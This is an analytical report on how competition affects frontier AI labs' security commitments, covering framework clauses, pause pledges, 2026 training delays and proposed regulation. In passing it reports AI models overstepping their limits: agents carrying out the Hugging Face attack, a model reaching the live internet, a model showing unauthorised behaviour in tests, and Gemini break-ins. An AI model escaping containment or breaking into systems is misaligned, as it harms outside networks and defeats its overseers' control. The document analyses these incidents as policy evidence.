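OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all wrote safety frameworks that let them relax their safeguards if rivals didn't match them. AI Lab Watch quotes the clauses, in Anthropic's case from a policy it has since replaced:

- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, admit to it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.
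- Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says its own adoption may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

The companies give similar reasons. Anthropic argued that its own models would add little risk if a careless rival already had equally dangerous ones. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. The argument is fairly good for theft, because a thief can go to the least secure lab. It is much weaker for containment, because if two labs each let a model escape, the second escape causes additional damage.

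OpenAI's clause is the strictest, but OpenAI may find it almost impossible to use honestly for security, because it can't inspect a rival's defences. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't prove its own security level either, so each lab will reasonably suspect the others of cutting corners. There is no public record of a company formally using one of these clauses. The clauses show that the labs expected competition to put pressure on their safeguards and wanted the option to relax them, but not that any lab spent less on security.

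A change to Anthropic's ASL-3 standard comes closer to showing that. The standard was meant to protect model weights against most attackers, apart from state programmes and about ten other groups with similar means. In May 2025, shortly before it had to comply, Anthropic also exempted insiders who can request access to the systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch thinks this exemption covers many employees, and therefore many outside attackers, because a hacker can often take over an employee's account.

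AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard in time, but that is a guess about the motive. Anthropic might have decided on technical grounds that such insiders belonged at the next level up, although RAND already includes insiders at SL3. But Anthropic could have made this change at any time, and it did so just when the old wording would have required faster security work or a later launch. Of the cases here, this one looks most like a direct trade of weight security for speed.

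In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' race model that the leader takes more risk as its lead shrinks.

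Amodei defends this kind of reasoning in general terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), where he writes that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also concedes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. If he is right that a lone pause would achieve little, dropping the pledge was sensible, but the public still lost a promise that didn't depend on anyone else's behaviour.

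In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development on their own if they approached a danger line, and that some of them cited competitors. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute isn't neutral, because it has campaigned for a pause since 2023, but anyone can check the changes by comparing the old and new versions of the published policies. The finding covers pledges to stop development but not specific defences against theft.

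By then Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing down together. According to the institute, the offer applied only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither company promised to go first, and the proposals didn't define what would start or end a pause. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that both companies released new flagship models and filed to go public in the same fortnight. A company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still compete until it gets one, so this isn't quite hypocrisy. But the June statements are weak evidence that either company is willing to give something up.

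### Complaints from staff

OpenAI employees were complaining in public in 2024. Jan Leike, who helped lead the company's team on controlling future, very capable AI, resigned that May and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he wanted the company to put much more effort into security, among other things.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, said he had warned the board in a memo that the company was badly unprepared for foreign agents trying to steal its weights and research secrets. He said the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal and disputed his description of its security.

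People who leave on bad terms may exaggerate, but in May of that year RAND found that even its priority measures weren't widely in place, which makes Aschenbrenner's description of the defences more believable. RAND's finding doesn't show whether competition caused the poor security. The labs had grown very fast from small research groups, and a fast-growing company can have poor security simply because nobody has got round to improving it.

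In November 2026, HuffPost Greece, retelling an Axios story based on more than 20 sources, reported that people at both OpenAI and Anthropic feared management would put profit and competition ahead of safety. Some wanted to stop training stronger models, while others thought the right safeguards could limit the danger. They were mostly worried about whether anyone could control the new models, not whether someone might steal them, and their fears concerned future decisions rather than one management had already made.

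Staff can also push a company towards caution. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had raised concerns. Labs compete for researchers as well as customers, so a lab that ignores its researchers may lose them to a rival.

### What the labs gave up in 2026

The same year also produced the best evidence that labs will accept delays.

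| When | What the company did | Reason given | Known cost | What it mainly concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic held back Mythos | Its hacking abilities | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Misuse |
| August | OpenAI paused some training | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, and more computing for monitoring | Containment |
| August | Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Containment |
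| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A model reached the live internet | No figure | Containment |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | A planned October release | Model behaviour |
| November | Anthropic announced a delay to pre-training | Security of the weights, and alignment | At least six weeks | Security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic began a 14-day hold on using new models for research | To limit AI systems building better ones | 14 days per model | Safety in general |

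#### OpenAI

OpenAI's August pause is evidence that competition doesn't always override security, because OpenAI paused even though its main rival didn't join in at first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause. According to Axios, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. That stop lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

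OpenAI had other reasons to stop, though. Its agents had just carried out the worst known attack of this kind, and continuing with the same setup risked another. Losing two weeks would also have hurt it less if, as Zvi thought, it had the stronger models that quarter.

The monitoring may cost more than the pause, because it continues after training restarts. The 20 per cent overhead is far above the 5 per cent in the earlier cost example. If it applied to every job, monitoring would occupy a sixth of the lab's machines. That share would be smaller if OpenAI monitored only its riskiest work this closely.

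OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive in one way, because tests revealed the problem before the public had the model. But a product that ignores its limits is hard to sell, so a company with no concern for outsiders might also have shelved it. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by the end of November, so the decision probably cost it no more than two months of sales of a better model.

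#### Anthropic

Anthropic said it saw no need to pause. Within two weeks, it reported in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Halting an evaluation may cost the company little in sales, but it leaves the company knowing less about its models for a while.

Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced on 30 November, concerned theft more directly than anything OpenAI did. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted it. According to Mathur, Anthropic set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its secrets.

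The company is now moving 100 or more employees to safety and security projects. They make up only about 2 per cent of its staff, but probably a much larger share of the people who know how to train a frontier model. Meanwhile, its rivals kept releasing models. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google released Gemini Neon, which Zvi says users liked a great deal.

The 14-day hold is a smaller sacrifice. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits that long before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says that safety and security work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Anthropic calls the hold experimental, and Amodei wants the law to require a hold of 60 to 90 days.

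If Anthropic trained three such models a year, the holds would add up to six weeks. Its researchers could carry on with the previous model during the holds, so the company would lose less than six weeks of progress. The hold doesn't protect against theft, since a thief can take a model on its first day. A company could use the time to check its defences, but the rule doesn't require this.

The Future of Life Institute cites Anthropic's loss of a Pentagon contract as a clear example of the company giving up revenue for its mission. Anthropic lost the contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over worries about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This shows that the company will turn down money on principle, but not that it will pay for stronger security, because refusing a sale doesn't slow research as security measures can.

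### Does good behaviour spread?

Amodei argues that competition can also push labs to adopt more responsible practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He thinks the same sometimes happens with customers and the press.

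On 12 September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. OpenAI would have had no reason to do this if it only wanted to get ahead.

Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither lab gives evaluators the full access it promised, because the labs have intellectual property to hide and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. Security and oversight conflict here because every evaluator with an employee's access is another insider who could leak research ideas. A lab that limits its evaluators' access for a good security reason can therefore also escape some scrutiny.

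Zvi also suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give the other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. Candidates also can't reward security practices they don't know about, and they can see a lab's monitoring and network limits no better than its customers can. A race to the top may therefore work better for practices a lab can announce, such as evaluators and published risk reports, than for shielded rooms and output limits.

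### Can outsiders check the delays?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the November delay happened. Outsiders did not see the original date and will not see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security work is good enough.

The author accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus had listed the delay among the risks to investors on 26 October, a month before Amodei presented it as an act of caution. This makes the delay more credible, because the company had little to gain by telling investors that it was slowing down. But a company could truthfully report a delay even if it would probably have missed the original date anyway.

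Tech Trenches also points out that the products that earn money arrived on time. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the shares began trading. This is a fair criticism of the headlines but a weaker criticism of the delay, because if Anthropic needs its next model to keep up with OpenAI, as its business plan assumes, starting training later will eventually mean a later product.

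Anthropic also held some products back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". The company was waiting for better ways to detect misuse, so the delays were for safety in general rather than protection against theft.

The 14-day hold is harder to verify than the training delay. Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which projects count as safety work. Much research could be classified as either safety or capabilities work. For example, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might make the model both safer and more capable. Evaluators inside the company could check these decisions if they had the access Anthropic promised them.

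All this evidence also depends on what companies and their critics choose to reveal. Companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a model for safety, but they don't announce a decision not to build an air gap. Staff and journalists tend to look for cases where a company put speed first. The number of known cases on each side is therefore weak evidence of how often companies choose security over speed.

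### Did competition cause the choices?

Competition almost certainly weakened the labs' promises, because the companies named rivals in the clauses and the February change. A lab that had become less worried about AI would have lowered its safeguards whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's leaders also seemed to have become more worried. Amodei's January essay warned that AI might soon build its own successor, and the company dropped its pledge a month later.

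Anthropic may instead have changed its view of what one company can achieve by stopping. That change would be reasonable, but the new view is still about competition. A revised view of risk is a more plausible explanation for the ASL-3 exemption, which doesn't mention rivals, but the record shows only when Anthropic made that exemption.

The delays are harder to interpret, partly because most followed an incident. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI faced embarrassment, outside investigations and the chance of a repeat. These were problems for OpenAI itself, so even a lab that cared only about profit might have paused. An incident can make protection profitable for a while, so the pause alone doesn't show whether OpenAI would have paid to protect outsiders beforehand. Outside pressure did affect what companies disclosed. KTVU says Google reported break-ins by its Gemini model only after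 an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, about four months after they happened.

Restraint before an incident is better evidence, and one of the two main examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. Anthropic feared that customers would use the model for hacking, which would mostly have hurt other people. But it also had political reasons for caution. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, in June, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. The government might have reacted more strongly to an earlier release.

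The November delay is the other example, although it was partly connected to the incidents. Amodei had written in his September essay that every frontier lab should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Anthropic also used much of the delay to protect its own weights, which even a purely selfish lab has a reason to do. The delay shows that competition doesn't always prevent spending on security, but it doesn't show that Anthropic spends as much as the public would want.

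#### Was it for the investors?

Anthropic made its largest changes around the time it sold shares to the public, so some people suspect it was trying to attract investors. The timing of events at OpenAI is evidence against a simple version of that explanation. OpenAI had filed for a listing in June, but by mid-September Sam Altman was calling a listing "ill-advised", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). OpenAI paused training in both August and September, so a lab can slow down without an approaching listing.

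Anthropic decided on the delay before its listing and publicized it heavily afterwards, when it had already raised the $81 billion. The listing may therefore explain the publicity better than it explains the delay. The upcoming listing might still have influenced the decision, since a theft just after the sale would have been disastrous for the new shareholders.

We can't infer much from the jump in the share price on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that day, and CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reports that the shares had dropped below the offer price of $83 on 24 November.

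Investors could have more influence from now on. In The Week's *Anthropic*, the columnist Parmy Olson compares the company with Facebook, which introduced harmful features after its 2012 listing while its chief executive kept talking about its mission. One delay in the first weeks of trading is too little evidence to judge whether Anthropic will do the same.

Some critics see a different commercial motive. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost from Axios, quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks, who calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large labs can afford the rules and small ones can't. This could explain why a large lab asks for laws, but not why it would delay its own model by six weeks when no law requires it and its strongest rivals are just as large.

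#### What remains unknown

We can't tell from the record how much more the labs would spend on security if they had no rivals. A lab without competitors would have more time, but it might also earn less and feel less need to protect its lead. We also don't know whether the weaker pledges changed any defences. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February and delayed its training for security reasons later the same year, so a written promise can be a poor guide to what a company does.

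Competition has probably weakened labs' security promises more than the defences they are building now. The ASL-3 exemption is the main evidence that it has weakened the defences too, but there is little evidence about the motive for the exemption. No lab has yet publicly faced a choice between speed and the most expensive protection, such as a full SL5 site.

January 2027 will provide a better test, because Amodei could still extend the delay. Extending it while OpenAI or Google was pulling ahead would be much stronger evidence than a six-week delay with a planned end date. If training starts on time, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether Anthropic finished the security work or started training before it was done.

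## Could rules or joint standards change the incentive?

A lab that slows down for security falls behind only if its rivals don't slow down too. A requirement that binds all labs removes this disadvantage, and some lab leaders now want one for that reason. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wrote on 30 November that shared standards would keep cautious companies from being "at a competitive disadvantage".

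In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, which uses invented figures, competition cut the security spending that was best for the lab from $607 million to $400 million. A rule requiring every rival to do the same work would bring it back to about $607 million, still well below the $900 million or more that would be best for society. Labs could therefore agree on a standard that removes the competitive pressure and still spend too little, because none of them would be counting the harm to outsiders.

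A common rule also works only if someone can check compliance. Otherwise a dishonest lab can avoid the spending that honest labs take on. Brundage et al. (2026) write that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Some checks are much easier than others. An inspector can measure a cable's data rate in an afternoon, but might need months to find out whether two layers of defence are independent.

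The other condition is that foreign companies outside the rule don't take the lead. IAPS's *After Mythos* puts China's AI industry roughly seven to eight months behind the US frontier. If security rules made American labs 10 per cent slower, they would lose about 1.2 months of that lead each year and use it up in about six years. Theft of the newest weights could remove most of the lead in a day. Foreign competition is therefore a weaker argument against security rules than against most other safety rules. The argument becomes stronger if Chinese labs catch up mainly through distillation and their own research, because American labs would then give up speed for little protection.

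### What current rules require

Most existing rules leave the level of security largely to the company.

| Rule | Who is covered | Security required | Who checks | If a company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored staff access, measures against insiders | The European Commission's AI Office | Under the AI Act, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
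| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights | The state attorney general, without routine inspections | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar large developers | A similar published framework | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
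| White House accord | The companies that signed | Safety assessments in general | Internal and external auditors | No legal penalty |

The EU Code is the most specific. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a policy based on it might look like. The draft requires an imaginary company to meet RAND's SL3 goal for protecting weights before it develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. METR chose that level as an illustration, and the Code doesn't prescribe it. The assessments Daily Sabah describes put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so a rule set at that level would mostly raise security at weaker labs. But Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

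In California, each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine companies that break theirs. A company that promises SL4 therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" security. The law's effect depends largely on how the state applies it, and Ziosi expects the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

Illinois has tried to solve the checking problem. *United States*, a survey of these laws by the lawyer Tam, reports that the state's SB 315 introduces annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. The audits will make labs' promises more reliable, but if an auditor only compares a lab with a policy the lab wrote itself, a lab with weak security and modest promises could pass every year.

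The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it focuses largely on voluntary measures such as outside audits. Trump calls the approach "self-policing". The accord covers most of the main American competitors, but a signatory can fall behind on security without breaking any law.

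A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance that the regulator finds out × fine > cost of complying

Suppose a protection costs a lab $2.5 billion a year in lost computing capacity, as in the earlier example. At Anthropic's October run rate of $81 billion, California's maximum fine is about $1 million, or six and a half minutes of revenue. The EU's fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be about $2.4 billion, but if regulators had a one in ten chance of finding the violation, the expected fine would be about $240 million.

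Small fines may be enough to make labs adopt cheap measures such as hardware login keys, especially since companies dislike bad publicity. To enforce expensive ones, a regulator would probably need the power to stop a lab's work. By the earlier estimate, a one-month delay costs $4–7 billion in revenue.

### A federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author, proposes that the US government define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would develop the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

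Federal examiners would then work inside the leading labs, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to buildings and models to check whether each model's safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft and misuse. The proposal limits the examiners to national security, so they would have no authority over content moderation or business decisions.

This meets the two main requirements of a common rule, because rivals would face the same levels and someone would check compliance. Its penalties are less complete, because the liability section deals with AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Companies doing that work could face civil penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings, but a lab with no defence contracts might face a much lower risk of penalties.

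The scale would be hard to write. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by whether an accident could have serious effects beyond the site, across it, or only near the material. For most facilities, it can work this out from the amount of radioactive material inside. AI has no comparable quantity that the agencies could measure before a lab trains a model.

### Power to stop a model

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises a law that Amodei outlined in November. The law would require companies to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe.

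A bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October was narrower, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

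That threshold is poorly suited to weak security, because the government would have to convince a judge that great harm was imminent, and by then a thief might already have the weights. Anthropic's broader framework from June goes further on security. Mediafax's *Anthropic propune reguli mai stricte pentru modelele avansate de inteligență artificială* reports that it would require strong cybersecurity programmes for models and the infrastructure that trains them.

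Several other proposals would also give governments more power:

- A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a powerful model before release. Companies would generally have to follow its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
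- In California, the governor's advisers want the state to set baseline standards, require independent checks during training and order emergency shutdowns, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports.

The National Security Agency's review would look at what a model can do and would start only when a company wanted to release it, though spies may be just as interested in unreleased models.

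In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says Congress could require companies to fix the theft of model weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks it entirely possible that China already steals American weights, although there is no public proof. That requirement would give companies a strong incentive to improve security. But a company can't prove that its weights haven't been stolen, so the law would need to specify a level of protection instead.

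It is uncertain whether Congress could pass such rules. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, and most bills need 60 votes to pass. Trump opposes anything that might hinder the industry, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Wiblin thinks protection against Chinese theft is popular enough in both parties that it still has a chance.

### Government help with SL5

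Rules make it costly for labs to neglect security, and public support reduces how much they must spend on it. This matters most for defences so expensive that a lab considering only its own losses from a breach would not buy them at all.

In the national sprint that Nevo proposes for IFP, the government would own the full SL5 sites and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. It would also provide help that companies can't buy. Federal agencies would develop background screening for lab staff, with exceptions to employment law if necessary. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for this. The agencies would also speed up security clearances so that key employees could read classified warnings. Every three months, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them through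 unknown software flaws and physical break-ins.

These exercises would be the best available test of a lab's claim to SL5. The government would also learn from them how to break into the labs, so Congress or a court would need to oversee how it used that knowledge.

IAPS, like Nevo, recommends a small pilot site, and also wants the National Security Agency to offer labs optional help with detecting threats. Neither plan compensates a lab for lost speed. If the government built a secure site but left its use optional, a lab might keep its fastest research somewhere more convenient. Public support would probably work best if labs were required to use it.

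### Could the labs agree among themselves?

Companies sometimes write common rules without a law requiring them to. RAND examined seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that their overseers include federal agencies and industry consortia.

AI companies have a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

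US antitrust law forbids competitors from entering agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The forum's director told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). An agreement to exchange warnings about hackers, or to use the same kind of login key, should be fairly safe under antitrust law because it hardly affects what customers can buy.

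An agreement to delay new models is legally riskier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to commit to common capability limits like those described earlier, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. If the companies agreed to this privately, a court might view them as competitors jointly holding back a better product.

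A safety motive may not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that this couldn't justify the ban. A narrow, temporary agreement to limit AI training might fare better in court, but the labs couldn't count on it.

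The legal risk is therefore greatest for agreements that would slow labs the most, and these cover the measures a lab is least likely to adopt alone. Congress could exempt such agreements or impose the limits itself, in which case labs would be obeying a law rather than making a private deal with their rivals.

### Who gains from strict rules?

Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. If a secure site cost $1 billion a year, it would take 1.25 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned $80 billion, but half the revenue of one that earned $2 billion. Strict rules could therefore protect the largest labs from new competitors.

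The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. But a small lab with a very good model would then be an attractive target. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has a better proposal, which is to exempt start-ups and universities only for models that aren't at the frontier, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. Small labs that reach the frontier could rent space in a shared secure site, if the government or a cloud company built one.

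Labs might also gain by making the rules too weak. Anthropic's bill and the Senate draft would both override some state laws, so a mild federal rule could free companies from a stricter one in California. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate in September to let states go further than federal law. They also want the government, rather than the companies, to set the standards.

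ARI accepts that federal rules should draw on the labs' technical knowledge, but argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight can't write their own rules. This seems right. Few people outside the labs know how a frontier training cluster works, so regulators have to listen to them, but regulators can still publish what the labs ask for and make the final decision themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. Lawmakers can compare bills this way only when a company's draft is public.

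### Secrecy and concentrated power

Strong security keeps out honest critics as well as spies. An SL5 site would let a small, vetted group control the most capable models while outside researchers, journalists and most employees knew little about them. If the government owned the site, some of that control would move to officials, who might be tempted to use the models for surveillance or hacking.

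Some of this secrecy already exists. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House won't publish details of its framework for judging the hacking abilities of frontier models. Reed, who wrote the article, grants that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but argues that the science is so young that there is little to hide yet. He adds that early access could help the government with offensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it is also what worries people who fear concentrated power.

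A security standard can be public even if a lab's defences stay secret. Regulators could publish the requirements, the auditor's name and whether each lab passed, while leaving out anything that would help an attacker. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a similar project, which calls for independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. Examiners could also report to Congress, so that one company and one government department don't control all the information.

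### Would better security speed up the race?

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that securing AI labs could make things worse, because each improvement in security would make racing a little more attractive. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so few would try. But if theft were impossible, the first company or country to build very powerful AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race.

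The author notes that this argument implies investors should avoid labs that states can steal from, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion. A likely explanation is that a thief also needs chips, engineers and customers, and that a stolen model soon goes out of date. Investors can therefore make money even if theft is possible, and better security may not lead them to invest much more.

Security can also make it easier to slow down. A lab that expects to lose its lead to thieves gains little by pausing, while a lab with a safe lead can use some of it for precautions, as the leader does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But a safe lead may make the lab overconfident, or give its government a reason to seek dominance. The author leaves misuse out of the argument and admits that the case for security is much stronger for people who worry mainly about misuse.

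### Open-weight models

On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download, so nobody has to steal it. If Chinese developers publish their best models and stay seven to eight months behind, guarding American weights delays the spread of a given ability by about that long. Even a temporary delay is valuable, because software makers could use those months to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

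Distillation can shorten the delay. Meserole warns that foreign rivals may also release distilled models openly, where criminals can use them. A rule on protecting weights would achieve more if labs also had to look for customers who were distilling their models.

The EU Code's security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This avoids spending money on guarding a model that thieves no longer need, although regulators would have to compare the models on dangerous abilities as well as average test scores.

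A strict rule could also encourage companies to publish their weights. California's law covers how companies protect unreleased weights, so a company that gives its weights away no longer has to guard them. Most frontier labs earn too much from selling access to do that, but a company that makes its money from cloud services or chips might. Hassabis's standards body would close this gap because it would review all frontier models before release, open or closed, from any country.

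Containment rules are still useful even if an equally capable model is free to download, because a hospital, for example, is better off if a lab's own agents never break into its network.
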